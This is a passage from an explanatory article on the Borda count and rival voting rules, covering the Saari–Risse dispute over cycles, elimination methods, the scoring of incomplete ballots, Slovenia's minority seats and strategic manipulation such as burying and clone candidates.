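|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ABC and 28 BAC | 48 | 20 | 28 |
| Ten cycles of ABC, BCA and CAB | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| One cycle of ACB, CBA and BAC | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 81 | 41 | 40 |

The 33 voters in the cycles put each candidate in each place equally often, so in Saari's view they favor nobody. Without them, every remaining voter ranks C last and B wins easily. Saari concludes that the cyclic ballots changed the majority winner from B to A, and that Condorcet's example therefore shows a flaw in Condorcet's own method.

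Risse points out that 21 of the same 33 voters prefer A to B and only 12 prefer B to A, so removing their ballots takes far more support from A than from B in that comparison. He accepts cancelling a pair of reversed ballots because this removes one vote from each side of every pairwise comparison. He would also cancel any larger set of ballots in which each pairwise vote is matched by an opposite one. Removing such a set doesn't change the result under either the Borda count or Kemeny's rule, but only the Borda count is also unaffected by removing cycles.

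Risse also objects that an equal share of the places concerns fairness to candidates, while the question was what the voters want. Saari could say instead that removing a cycle loses no information about how high each candidate stands on the ballots, but that matters only to someone who already accepts the Borda count's premise that an election should measure this. Risse adds that even ABC and CBA may not cancel, since those two voters might be telling us that B is the safe choice.

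A defender of Saari can point out that the 33 voters also prefer B to C and C to A, both by 21 to 12. So among these voters, each candidate wins one contest and loses another by the same margin. Saari and Risse disagree about whether this makes their votes uninformative or gives three separate majorities, each entitled to count.

Saari also argues that majority comparisons treat rational voters as if they were irrational. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. Three voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would produce these results, but so would four other groups, each of which includes voters whose own preferences are circular. Saari thinks a cycle is the right answer for those four groups, but majority comparisons cannot distinguish them from the first. Risse accepts this as an objection to plain majority comparisons but considers it irrelevant to Kemeny's rule,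 because voters who submit rankings cannot have circular preferences, and voters without rankings cannot fill in a Borda ballot either.

Saari (2006), in *Which is better*, answers that the Borda count can handle circular preferences by turning them into a tie, because a Borda score is a sum of pairwise votes. This reply undermines his own argument, because if Borda scores depend only on the pairwise votes, the Borda count cannot distinguish the five cases either.

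Risse concludes that both methods are reasonable and that neither side can refute the other, whereas Saari doubts that "reasonable" means much as Risse uses it. Risse seems to be right that neither side can refute the other. The cancellation of cycles follows from caring about candidates' places, so it can't be a neutral argument for caring about them.

### Black's rule

No voting rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally can be consistent and also elect every Condorcet winner. Young showed that the only consistent rules of this kind are scoring rules, and in the example with 100 voters, every scoring rule puts B above the Condorcet winner.

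The simplest combination is Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. It elects A from Condorcet's 81 ballots and B from his 60. Daunou, whose hostile report helped turn the French Institute against Borda's method, made a similar proposal in 1803. When there was no Condorcet winner, he wanted a plurality vote among the candidates who had not lost every contest.

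Black's rule violates consistency, as shown by the earlier example in which two groups each elect B but together elect A. It is monotonic, however, meaning that a winner never loses because some voters move that candidate up. Moving the winner up cannot help any rival in a head-to-head contest, so no rival can become the Condorcet winner, and the winner's lead in Borda points can only grow.

Young and his co-author Levenglick called Black's proposal "somewhat ad hoc", because Black had not derived it from properties that a voting method should have. Barberà and Bossert set out to fill this gap. They start from the observation that Borda and majority rule agree about A and B whenever no ballot has another candidate between them. Two conditions extend this agreement to all ballots and characterize the Borda count:

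- If only one side's ballots have candidates between A and B, society compares the sums described above, adding voters and intervening candidates.
- Suppose that one voter who prefers A and another who prefers B each have a candidate between the two. If each voter swaps A with the candidate next to it in the gap, A drops one place on the first ballot and rises one place on the second, and society's ranking of A and B stays the same.

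The second condition cancels intervening candidates on opposite sides one for one. In Condorcet's example, A has one such candidate and B has ten, so B is left with nine. The first condition then gives A 41 and B 40 + 9 = 49.

For Black's rule, Barberà and Bossert apply both conditions only to elections without a Condorcet winner. They also require that a Condorcet winner come first when there is one, and that the order of the existing candidates stay the same when new candidates join and every voter ranks the new ones above them, provided neither the original nor the larger election has a Condorcet winner. As far as they know, this is the first characterization of Black's rule, but it only partly addresses the objection that switching from one principle to the other is ad hoc, because the switch is written into the conditions.

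### Nanson's and Baldwin's eliminations

Another way to combine the principles is to use Borda scores to eliminate candidates. Nanson's method, described earlier, removes every candidate at or below the average score in each round. Baldwin's method, which Joseph Baldwin set out in 1926, removes only the candidate with the lowest score. On Condorcet's 81 ballots, both methods eliminate C, who has 33 points, and then elect A, who beats B by 41 to 40.

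Nanson's and Baldwin's methods can disagree when there is no Condorcet winner. In the election with 60 voters, the Borda scores are 58 for A, 69 for B and 53 for C, and the average is 60. Nanson's method removes both A and C because they score below the average, so B wins. Baldwin's method removes only C, which has the lowest score, and A then beats B by 33 to 27.

A Condorcet winner survives either procedure because its Borda score is above the average in every round, no matter which other candidates have been eliminated. Goto and Nakada (2026) prove in *Recursive Borda Aggregation* that a procedure that eliminates by Borda score elects every Condorcet winner if and only if it never removes a candidate with an above-average score.

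Condorcet's ballots help explain the "only if". Suppose the 30 voters in the ten cycles of ABC, BCA and CAB switch to ten cycles of ACB, CBA and BAC. Every Borda score stays the same, since a cycle of either kind gives each candidate three points. But B now beats A by 50 to 31 and C by 59 to 22, so B becomes the Condorcet winner. The tellers cannot work out from the scores alone which of the two candidates above the average is the Condorcet winner, so they have to keep both. Among all methods of this kind that elect Condorcet winners, Baldwin's removes the fewest candidates in a given round and Nanson's the most.

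Goto and Nakada characterize these methods by applying Young's conditions to the decision about who drops out, instead of to the final result. In outline, they require the following:

- The method treats all candidates alike, and declares a complete tie if every one-to-one contest is a tie.
- If there is only one voter, that voter's first choice survives the first round.
- If two separate groups would both drop a candidate, the combined electorate drops that candidate too. A group in which everyone ties has no effect on whom another group drops.
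- The order of the survivors is the one the method would give if only they had stood.

None of these conditions involves points or majorities, but together they imply that the method must eliminate candidates by Borda score and elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. One more requirement determines whether the method is Baldwin's or Nanson's. It is Baldwin's if, whenever two groups' lists of candidates to drop overlap, the combined electorate drops exactly the candidates on both lists. It is Nanson's if a candidate who ties every contest always goes out in the first round.

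That last requirement means Nanson's method can remove a candidate who never loses a contest. If a candidate beats some rivals and ties with the others, the candidate's score may be exactly average once the beaten rivals are gone. Baldwin's method always leaves such a candidate in first place, at worst in a tie.

Both methods violate Young's consistency, and Goto and Nakada give an example that also bears on the dispute about cycles. Six voters cast 3 ABC ballots, 2 BCA and 1 CAB. The scores are 7 for A, 7 for B and 4 for C, so C is eliminated and A beats B by 4 to 2. Twelve more voters then cast 4 ballots each of BAC, CBA and ACB, which on their own tie all three candidates at 12 points. In the combined count, C is still eliminated, with 16 points to 19 for each of the others, but B now beats A by 10 to 8. The added ballots form four cycles, which don't affect the Borda ranking while all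 three candidates are present. Once C is eliminated, these ballots favor B, because eight of the twelve voters prefer B to A.

Eliminations also cost these methods their monotonicity. Here is an example for Baldwin's method with 20 voters:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A | B | C |
| 5 | B | C | A |
| 5 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A has 21 points, B 20 and C 19. C drops out, and A beats B by 13 to 7. If the last two voters instead rank A above B and vote CAB, A rises to 23 points and B falls to 18, so B drops out instead of C. C then beats A by 12 to 8, so moving up on two ballots makes A lose the election.

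Under Nanson's method, raising the winner on a ballot can't make it lose when there are three candidates, because the change can't lift a rival from at or below the average score to above it. With four candidates, the winner can lose this way. Suppose 3 voters rank the candidates DABC, 2 ABCD, 3 BCAD, 2 CDAB, 1 CABD and 1 CBAD. D is eliminated first, then B and C together, and A wins. If the last voter moves A above B, B's first-round score falls from 19 to the average of 18. B is then eliminated in the first round along with D, and C beats A by 7 to 5.

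According to Goto and Nakada, Smith showed in 1973 that among elimination methods based on scoring rules, only those that use Borda scores are sure to keep a Condorcet winner. The University of Melbourne used these methods, as did the city of Marquette, Michigan, which repealed its ordinance in 1933 because the count was so complicated, an objection that computers have since removed. In 2022 the law professor Edward Foley and Maskin proposed Total Vote Runoff, a close relative of Baldwin's method, for American elections. They argued that Nick Begich had lost Alaska's instant runoff although most voters preferred him to the winner, Mary Peltola.

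### How often does the choice matter?

If there are three candidates and every ranking is equally likely, a large electorate has a Condorcet winner about 91 percent of the time. A voter who ranks A above B also ranks A above C in two cases out of three, so A's results against B and C have a correlation of 1/3. For large electorates, the chance that A beats both is then 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or 30.4 percent. Only one candidate can beat both others, so the chances for the three candidates add up to 91.2 percent. This model assumes that voters' opinions follow no common pattern. If the opinions can all be placed along a single line, such as from left to right, a Condorcet winner always exists, apart from ties.

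Researchers have used simulations since the 1970s to measure how often each rule elects the Condorcet winner when one exists. A table at Accurate Democracy gives results that Chamberlin and Cohen published in 1978 for four candidates and 1,000 voters. In the first column of figures, rankings are random. In the other columns, voters have positions on four issues and prefer the nearest candidate, and the candidates are either bunched together or more widely spread.

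| Rule | Random rankings | Candidates bunched | Medium spread | Wide spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 89% | 85% | 86% | 97% |
| Instant runoff | 92% | 32% | 60% | 84% |
| Plurality | 69% | 27% | 33% | 70% |

Borda fails to elect the Condorcet winner in 3 to 15 percent of these elections, and plurality fails in 30 to 73 percent. Centrist candidates with similar positions split first-place votes, which hurts them under plurality and instant runoff, but under Borda they still earn points for second and third places. So in simulations based on positions on issues, the Borda winner and the majority winner are usually the same person, and replacing plurality with either principle would matter much more than the choice between them.

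Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, reached a similar result. He compared seven methods while varying the numbers of voters, candidates and issues, the correlation between issues and the spread of the candidates. He also measured how well each method maximized voters' total utility. Borda, Black's rule and Coombs's method, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places, did well on both tests. Plurality did badly, and approval voting and the two runoff methods came in between.

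Reilly writes that Merrill simulated elections with 25 voters and that Borda was the most likely of the seven methods to elect the Condorcet winner. That cannot be quite right, because one of the seven was Black's rule, which always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Merrill's simulations also suggested that candidates seeking votes don't converge on the median voter under plurality and the runoff methods, whereas Cox found that they do under Borda.

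Unlike simulated voters, real voters often do not rank every candidate. Fox and Bruyns's recount of American elections, described earlier, is a useful check for the easiest cases, where the Condorcet winner is also a majority favourite. Such candidates almost always won under Borda too, but in Sarah Vance's Alaskan district the result depended on how the count treated incomplete ballots.

Nauru's ballots are complete, so the recounts of its 2025 election don't depend on a convention for scoring incomplete ballots. But the recounts compare the scoring rules only with one another. As Condorcet's cycles show, two sets of ballots can give each candidate the same number of first places, second places and so on, yet have different majority winners. The published figures therefore can't show how often Nauru's voters elected the candidates whom a majority preferred.

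## How are points given when voters rank only some candidates?

Nauru avoids incomplete ballots by making voters number every candidate. Where voters may stop earlier, the Borda count needs a further rule for the candidates they leave out. Suppose a voter ranks r of the m candidates. Three rules are common:

- Under the zero rule, a first place earns m − 1 points, a second m − 2 and so on, as usual, and unranked candidates get nothing.
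- Under the sharing rule, ranked candidates also keep their usual points, but the unranked ones divide the leftover points equally. Each of them gets (m − r − 1)/2.
- Under the modified Borda count, a first place earns r points, a second r − 1, and the last candidate on the ballot 1. Unranked candidates get nothing, so a short ballot carries fewer points.

If everybody ranks every candidate, the three rules always agree. Suppose instead that, of 100 voters, 45 name only A and 55 rank four candidates BACD:

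| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 245 | 165 | 55 | 0 | A |
| Sharing | 245 | 210 | 100 | 45 | A |
| Modified | 210 | 220 | 110 | 55 | B |

B is the majority favourite, but only the modified count elects B. Each of the 55 complete ballots gives B one point more than A under every rule. Each of the other 45 ballots puts A ahead of B by 3 points under the zero rule, 2 under the sharing rule and 1 under the modified count. These 45 voters indicated only that they prefer A to B. The zero rule scores A against B as if they had ranked B last, the sharing rule as if they had ranked B third, and the modified count as if they had ranked B second.

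The rules differ more as the number of candidates, m, grows. A ballot that names only A puts A ahead of each rival by m − 1, m/2 or 1 point, depending on the rule, which with ten candidates means 9, 5 or 1.

### When does it pay to name only a favourite?

Under the zero rule, B's supporters defeat their own candidate by ranking A second. If 41 of the 55 had named only B, A would have lost 82 points and B would have won by 165 to 163. Naming only a first choice never takes a point from that candidate or gives one to a rival, so it is the safest ballot for anyone who cares only about electing a favourite. However, it gives the voter no say among the other candidates. If every voter names only one candidate, the count becomes plurality, with each vote worth m − 1 points.

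Under the sharing rule, a voter who ranks only some candidates helps their favorite against some rivals and hurts it against others. When one of B's supporters names only B, the other three candidates get 1 point each. Compared with a full ranking, A loses a point, C stays level and D gains one. A is B's strongest rival here, so B would win by 210 to 209 if 36 of the 55 supporters did this. If D had been the strongest rival, the same ballots would have narrowed B's lead.

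The modified count removes the incentive to leave candidates off a ballot, because doing so can shrink a favourite's lead but never widen it. For example, a BACD ballot puts B ahead of A, C and D by 1, 2 and 3 points, whereas a ballot that names only B puts B ahead of each by 1.

A's supporters, who all ranked only A, could therefore have gained by ranking more candidates. If they had voted ACDB, A would have won by 345 points to 265. That ranking might be sincere, or it might be burying, which means ranking a strong rival lower than one sincerely would. The modified count encourages voters to rank more candidates but doesn't ensure that they rank them sincerely.

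### Emerson's case and the objection to it

Emerson prefers the modified count for the multi-option votes he wants parliaments to hold. In a 2013 article, *The original Borda count and partial voting*, he argues that if a first preference always earns full points, voters have a reason to name only one option. If they do, the Borda count becomes the plurality vote that Borda wanted to replace. Under the modified count, members have to rank all the options to give their own proposal the full m points. A proposal's sponsor also gains if an opponent ranks it third instead of fifth, and so has a reason to talk to opponents.

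Emerson also thinks Borda may have intended the modified count. Borda gave 1 point for last place, and if "last" means the last preference a voter casts, his scale produces the modified count. But the ballots in Borda's worked example are complete, so his scale is weak evidence of how he would have scored incomplete ones.

Critics object that the modified count penalises people who have no further preferences. A voter who supports A and sees no difference between the other nine candidates votes truthfully by ranking only A. That ballot gives A a lead of 1 point over each rival, whereas ranking the other nine in random order would give A an average lead of 5 points.

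In an election with 14 voters, 5 name only A, 5 name only B, 2 rank the candidates CAB and 2 rank them CBA. C wins the modified count with 12 points to 11 each for A and B, although C has the fewest first places and loses to each of them head to head by five votes to four. The four complete ballots outweigh the ten short ones. Under the sharing rule, A and B tie with 14.5 points each and C has 13.

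Emerson's argument is strongest for a committee whose members have a short list of options, time to study all of them, and some duty to look for a compromise. In a public election with a dozen little-known candidates, it is harder to justify giving a ballot less influence because the voter ranked only the names they knew.

### What separates the three rules?

The zero rule, the sharing rule and the modified count come from three ways of calculating the Borda score that are equivalent on complete ballots. On incomplete ballots, counting the rivals a voter ranks below a candidate gives the zero rule, deducting a point for each rival ranked above gives the modified count, and subtracting the number above from the number below gives the sharing rule.

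Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *The Borda Class*, call these versions pessimistic, optimistic and averaged. Their optimistic version gives ranked candidates the usual points and each unranked candidate m − r − 1. Each ballot then gives candidates the same leads over one another as under the modified count, so the results are the same. Their three-ballot example shows that the versions can disagree. One voter ranks only A and then B, another ranks only B, and the third ranks C, D, A, B. B wins under the pessimistic version, A and B tie under the averaged one, and A and C tie under the optimistic one.

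To find out what separates the versions, Terzopoulou and Endriss extend Young's approach to incomplete ballots. They begin with four conditions that only scoring rules meet. The rule must treat voters alike, treat candidates alike and satisfy consistency, and a large enough number of copies of one group must be able to outweigh any other group. Two more conditions produce equal steps between the ranked candidates:

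- Monotonicity: if a winner swaps places with a candidate whom some voter ranked higher, that winner then wins alone.
- Top-cancellation: suppose all voters rank the same set of candidates above the rest, and every one-to-one contest within the set is a tie. Then either all of the set win or none of them does.

Together these leave only one thing open, namely how many points an unranked candidate gets, as long as it is fewer than the last ranked candidate gets. To see what the choice involves, take a voter who named only A out of four candidates and now adds C in second place. The points on that ballot change as follows:

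| Version | A | C | B and D, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (zero rule) | 3, unchanged | 0 to 2 | 0, unchanged |
| Averaged (sharing rule) | 3, unchanged | 1 to 2 | 1 to 0.5 |
| Optimistic (modified count) | 3, unchanged | 2, unchanged | 2 to 1 |

One further condition distinguishes each version from the others. Only the pessimistic version satisfies "bot-indifference", which requires, roughly, that B's and D's chances not depend on how many other candidates share the bottom of the ballot with them. Only the optimistic version satisfies "dom-power", which captures the idea that C shouldn't gain on A by moving into second place, since the voter preferred A to C all along. Full cancellation, which applies Young's cancellation condition to incomplete ballots, selects the averaged version.

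Full cancellation alone rules out most of the alternatives. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that the averaged version is the only rule that satisfies it along with consistency, monotonicity and equal treatment of candidates. The averaged version is therefore the natural choice for anyone who accepts Young's argument for the Borda count.

The sharing rule is also the only one of the three that never elects a Condorcet loser when ballots are incomplete. Under this rule, a candidate's score differs from the average by half the sum of its margins in the one-to-one contests, so a candidate who loses them all scores below average and cannot win. In the 14-voter example, the modified count elects such a candidate. Terzopoulou and Endriss give an example in which the zero rule does too, with nine voters and four candidates. Four voters name only A, and the other five rank A last, behind B, C and D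 in various orders. A wins with 12 points to 10 for each rival.

All three versions assume that voters prefer the candidates they rank to those they leave out. But voters may instead leave out candidates they have never heard of. In earlier work, Terzopoulou and Endriss proposed a "shortsighted" Borda count for such cases, which gives unranked candidates as many points as the lowest candidate the voter ranked.

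### Slovenia's two minority seats

Slovenia reserves one of the 90 seats in its National Assembly for its Italian community and one for its Hungarian community, and its 1992 election law required a Borda count for both. Each community contains two or three interest groups. Supporters of the Borda count argued that it would usually elect somebody acceptable to all the groups, whereas under plurality one group would defeat the others.

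The law gave a first place as many points as there were candidates on the ballot paper, and each later place one point less. An unranked candidate got zero. Because a last place earned 1 point, voters hurt a rival more by leaving them unranked than by ranking them last. With two candidates, this could defeat the one most voters preferred. A voter who ranked only their favourite gave that candidate a 2-point lead, but a voter who ranked both gave their favourite a 1-point lead. If 40 voters ranked only A and 60 ranked B first and A second, A would win by 140 points to 120.

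In 2008, officials gave unranked candidates 1 point instead of zero, the same as a candidate ranked last. This removed the extra penalty for being unranked and made the count equivalent to one that scores ranked candidates from m − 1 down to 0 and gives unranked candidates zero. A voter who named only a favourite still gave that candidate the largest possible lead over every rival.

Roughly 42 percent of voters ranked a second candidate, and the 2008 totals fit that figure. DVK's *Official Results*, from Slovenia's State Election Commission, list five candidates for each seat. A ballot with one name gave that candidate 5 points and the other four 1 point each, for a total of 9, while a complete ballot gave 15. If everyone had named one candidate, the 1,337 valid ballots for the Italian seat would have given 12,033 points, but the candidates received 15,137. Ranking more candidates added at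 most 6 points per ballot, so at least 518 voters, or 39 percent, must have ranked a second candidate to produce the extra 3,104 points. The same calculation for the Hungarian seat also gives 39 percent. If the true share was 42 percent, at least five in six of these voters also ranked a third candidate, which means most voters ranked either one candidate or at least three.

These short ballots weakened the case for using Borda at all. Voters must report their second choices for a count to find the candidate whom rival groups will accept, and more than half apparently didn't.

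By 2011, when two candidates stood for the Hungarian seat, officials had gone back to giving unranked candidates zero points. Giving an unranked candidate 1 point would have produced 3 points per ballot, or 9,972 in all, but the totals in DVK's *Official Results* add up to 7,492. First places account for 2 points on each of the 3,324 valid ballots, so the remaining 844 points must come from second places, which means that 25 percent of voters ranked both candidates. Each of these voters cut their favourite's lead on their ballot from 2 points to 1. The second places did not change the result, because László Göncz, who won by 5,135 points to 2,357, must have had at least 2,146 of the 3,324 first places.

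Reference works often still list Slovenia as using the Borda count, but it has since switched these seats to plurality. DVK still reported the 2014 results in points, though both winners were unopposed. Under the consolidated law in DVK's *Zakon o volitvah v državni zbor* (2021), voters choose one candidate, and the one with the most votes wins the seat. Parliament had amended the law in 2017 and 2021, so one of those amendments probably made the change. It was more likely the 2021 one, because ElectionGuide (2018) still described the seats as Borda contests in June 2018, though that description may have been out of date.

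For the latest election, ODIHR's *Republic of Slovenia Parliamentary Elections 22 March 2026* (2026), a report by Europe's main election-monitoring body, reports one vote per valid ballot. Ferenc Horváth kept the Hungarian seat with 2,336 votes to 888. Felice Žiža kept the Italian seat against three opponents with 802 of 1,935 votes, or 41 percent. In 2022 he had beaten a single opponent with 60.8 percent, according to STA's *Both minority MPs re-elected*. The Borda count had been meant to collect voters' lower preferences, but the 1,133 people who voted for somebody else in 2026 could no longer record whether Žiža was their second choice or their last.

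## How can voters and parties manipulate these rules?

Voters who leave names off a Borda ballot may have nothing more to report. Others rank every candidate, but in an order they don't believe in. The best-known tactic of this kind is burying, which means ranking a strong rival insincerely low. In an often repeated story, a critic warned Borda about this tactic, and Borda replied that his scheme was "only intended for honest men".

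### Burying a rival

In the earlier election with 100 voters, C wins the Borda count. Thirty of the voters rank the candidates BCA. They can't give B any more points, because B is already first on their ballots, but they can take points from C by voting BAC. The scores change as more of them do so:

| BCA voters who vote BAC | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 102 | 108 | C |
| 7 | 97 | 102 | 101 | B |
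| 11 | 101 | 102 | 97 | B |
| 13 | 103 | 102 | 95 | A |
| 30 | 120 | 102 | 78 | A |

Each BCA voter who switches to BAC moves one point from C to A and leaves B's score unchanged. B passes C after seven switches, and A ties B after twelve. With 13 or more, the BCA voters elect A, the candidate they like least.

The tactic works because C's lead depends partly on second places from B's supporters. It backfires if too many of them switch, moving C from second to last, because every complete ballot awards the same total number of points and those C loses go to A. Between 7 and 11 of B's 30 supporters have to switch, which takes a good forecast and a way to decide who does so. If each of the 30 separately concludes that C is the rival to beat, they all switch and A wins easily.

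C's supporters may bury B at the same time. If eight BCA voters bury C, B wins with 102 points to 100 for C and 98 for A. But if three of the 20 CBA voters also vote CAB, A wins with 101 points to 100 for C and 99 for B, despite being the Condorcet loser by the voters' sincere preferences. Borda can never elect the Condorcet loser of the ballots cast, but A beats C by 53 to 47 on these ballots, so A is not the Condorcet loser on them.

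Under the Dowdall rule, B wins the sincere vote with 62 points to 61.67 for A and 59.67 for C, so B's supporters have no reason to bury anyone. A switch from BCA to BAC now moves only 1/6 of a vote, but three such switches are enough to elect A. Instead, A's supporters can gain by burying B. If three of the 12 ABC voters vote ACB, B drops to 61.5 and A wins. Up to 11 of them can do this safely, but a twelfth would bring C level with A. Smaller steps between the lower places reduce the effect of each buried ballot, but a few such ballots can still overturn a narrow lead.

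### Lowering a rival or raising a compromise

Voters can also compromise, which means ranking an acceptable candidate with a good chance above their true favourite. The weights determine which tactic is more tempting. Moving a second choice to last place costs that candidate w2 − wm points, and moving the same candidate to first place adds w1 − w2. The two amounts always add up to w1 − wm, so weights that make one tactic weaker make the other stronger. With ten candidates, and with w1 − wm set to 1, they are:

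| Rule | Loss from second to last | Gain from second to first |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 1 |
| Dowdall | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Borda | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Anti-plurality | 1 | 0 |

Plurality voters gain nothing by burying but may have good reason to compromise by deserting a hopeless favourite, while Borda voters are in nearly the opposite position. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) simulated eight voting rules and found plurality the most vulnerable to compromising. Borda was among the four rules most vulnerable to strategic voting overall, and instant-runoff voting was the least vulnerable.

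### Adding candidates

A party can also change the result before anyone votes, by nominating more candidates. Suppose 11 voters stand at positions 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 on a political line, and each prefers the nearest candidate. A is at 5¼ and B at 6¼. The voters from 0 to 5 prefer A and the rest prefer B, so A wins by 6 to 5. Two more candidates then enter on B's side of the line, C at 8¼ and D at 10¼. The numbers of voters who rank each candidate above each rival are now:

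| | Above A | Above B | Above C | Above D | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 7 | 8 | 21 |
| B | 5 | – | 8 | 9 | 22 |
| C | 4 | 3 | – | 10 | 17 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | 6 |

B wins, although A still has six of the 11 first places and no voter has changed their ranking of A against B. The voter at 7 ranks C between B and A, and the voter at 8 ranks D between them. Each newcomer adds one point to B's lead over A on one ballot. No voter who prefers A ranks a newcomer between A and B, so no ballot offsets these gains. The Dowdall rule would still elect A on these ballots, by 7.58 to 6.17.

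Clones, candidates so similar that voters rank them next to each other, have a stronger effect. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, and one side then adds a clone:

| Candidates | Borda scores | Plurality votes |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 60, B 40 | A 60, B 40 |
| A, its clone A2, and B | A 110, A2 110, B 80 | A 30, A2 30, B 40 |
| A, B, and B's clone B2 | A 120, B 140, B2 40 | A 60, B 40, B2 0 |

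In the middle row, half of each side prefers A to A2 and half the reverse. Under plurality, the clones split A's support and B wins. Under Borda, A's lead over B grows from 20 points to 30, because A's supporters now have two candidates to rank above B.

In the last row, everyone ranks B just above B2, perhaps because B2 is an obscure colleague from the same party. The minority's candidate wins for the same reason as in the earlier election with 55 ABC and 45 BCA ballots. If c clones all rank directly below B, each of B's supporters gives B a lead of c + 1 points over A, so 10 percent of the voters could defeat the other 90 percent with nine clones. The trick depends on how A's supporters rank the clones. If half of each side preferred B2 to B, A would win with 120 points to 90 for each of the others. A's party can also restore A's lead by nominating its own clone, so both sides have a reason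 to keep nominating clones.

The Dowdall system limits how much a party can gain by running clones. Suppose 60 voters rank A first and B second, while 40 rank B first, B's clones next and A last. B gets 40 points from first places and 30 from second places, for a total of 70 however many clones run. A gets 60 points plus a share of 40 that shrinks as the clones push A down, so three clones are enough to elect B. But clones can't defeat a candidate with more than two thirds of the first places, whereas under Borda enough clones can defeat any majority short of unanimity. Politicians in Nauru, which uses Dowdall, still seem to find the tactic worthwhile. Roland Kun, a member of parliament there, has described factions running "buffer candidates" to lower their main rivals' totals.

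### Kiribati's presidential nominations

Kiribati, another Pacific island state, used a Borda count in parliament to decide who could run for president. Each member ranked four names, worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the four candidates with the most points went on to a national plurality election. Reilly retells the nominations of 1991 from a study by Howard Van Trease. The country's first president, Ieremia Tabai, had served the three terms that the constitution allowed, and four groups put forward two names each. The 41 members voted as follows:

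| Candidate | Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teatao Teannaki | Government | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| Roniti Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
| Boanareke Boanareke | Government | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| Beniamina Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
| Teburoro Tito | Opposition | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Matakite Bamatang | Opposition | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
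| Tabwea Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
| Tewareka Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

Tito, the popular leader of the opposition, had ten first places and lost to two candidates who had none. The government and a group of independents, the Waaki ae Boou, had agreed to trade lower places. The totals suggest that most government members ranked the candidates Teannaki, Boanareke, Tinga, Teiwaki, while most of their partners ranked them Teiwaki, Tinga, Boanareke, Teannaki. The two leaders, Teannaki and Teiwaki, thus got first places from their own groups, and the lesser candidates, Boanareke and Tinga, got second and third places from both.

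Boanareke and Tinga were dummy candidates, meant to absorb points. Every member had to rank four candidates, and could give the 3 points for second place to a dummy who threatened no one. Both dummies went home to their islands, did not campaign, and together received less than 10 percent of the vote in the national election, which Teannaki won.

Reilly reasonably calls the vote a clear case of strategic manipulation, but the coalition's size mattered as much as its strategy. Its two leaders had 28 of the 41 first places. The other side seems to have coordinated too, since the second, third and fourth places of Bamatang, Teitiniman and Tentoa fit a shared list, but it was too small. Even if all 15 members who ranked Tito had put him first, he would have had 60 points, too few to overtake Tinga.

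The weights made the sweep possible. If only first places had counted, the four group leaders would have been nominated. Under Dowdall weights, Tito would have won a nomination in third place with 12.2 points, and Tinga, with 10.8, would have missed out. The coalition could have adapted by giving its dummies some first places, but its leaders would then have had fewer. Van Trease wondered how long people would tolerate a system that let backroom deals eliminate popular candidates. Kiribati abandoned the system in 2002.

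Reilly doubted that enough voters in Nauru's general elections could coordinate like this, but he concluded that such manipulation is a real danger in small committees.

### Measuring manipulability

Some opportunity to manipulate is unavoidable. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that when at least three candidates can win and voters may submit any ranking, every rule except a dictatorship sometimes lets a voter gain by submitting a false ranking. In a dictatorship, the same voter's first choice always wins. The theorem covers every rule that picks a single winner from rankings, so it isn't an argument against Borda in particular.

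One way around the theorem is to limit the rankings that voters may submit. Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi, in *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count*, show that, under a mild condition, Borda satisfies Arrow's independence condition only if the permitted rankings are a single ranking and its rotations, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. No real electorate is so restricted. With these three ballots, nobody can gain by lying, because an honest ballot already gives each candidate the largest permitted lead over every candidate ranked below it.

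The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't show how often lying helps a voter, or by how much. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) sorts attempts to compare voting rules into measures of how difficult manipulation is, how much is gained from it and how often it occurs. Borda does well on some of these measures and badly on others.

The best-known defense of Borda concerns manipulation by small groups of voters. Saari's *Susceptibility to manipulation* (1990) compared how vulnerable scoring rules are to this and found Borda the least vulnerable when there are three candidates. The trade-off between burying and compromising also favors Borda. With three candidates, burying a second choice changes the gap between two leading candidates by s, the middle weight, and compromising changes it by 1 − s. At Borda's s = 1/2, neither tactic changes the gap by more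 than half the value of a first place. With more candidates, another rule is the least vulnerable, although Saari found that Borda still does fairly well. Reilly quotes a later statement in which Saari credits Borda with minimizing manipulation by small groups and doesn't mention the number of candidates, but the 1990 result supports that claim only for three.

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) examines whether a group of voters of any size could get a result they all prefer by changing their ballots while everyone else votes sincerely. Suppose that of 120 voters, 40 rank three candidates ABC and 16 choose each of the other five orders. A wins the Borda count with 144 points to 120 for B and 96 for C. If the 48 voters who prefer B to A all vote BCA, they raise B's score to 136 and cut A's to 128, so B wins. Under plurality, the same 48 can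 all vote for B, but A still wins with 56 votes because none of them were voting for A in the first place, so they cannot reduce A's total.

Durand generalises this example. Each voter adopts one favored ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Every rule has a critical value of θ. Below it, a large electorate is almost certain to be open to manipulation by some coalition, and above it almost certain not to be. A low critical value is therefore good:

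| Rule | Critical θ | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
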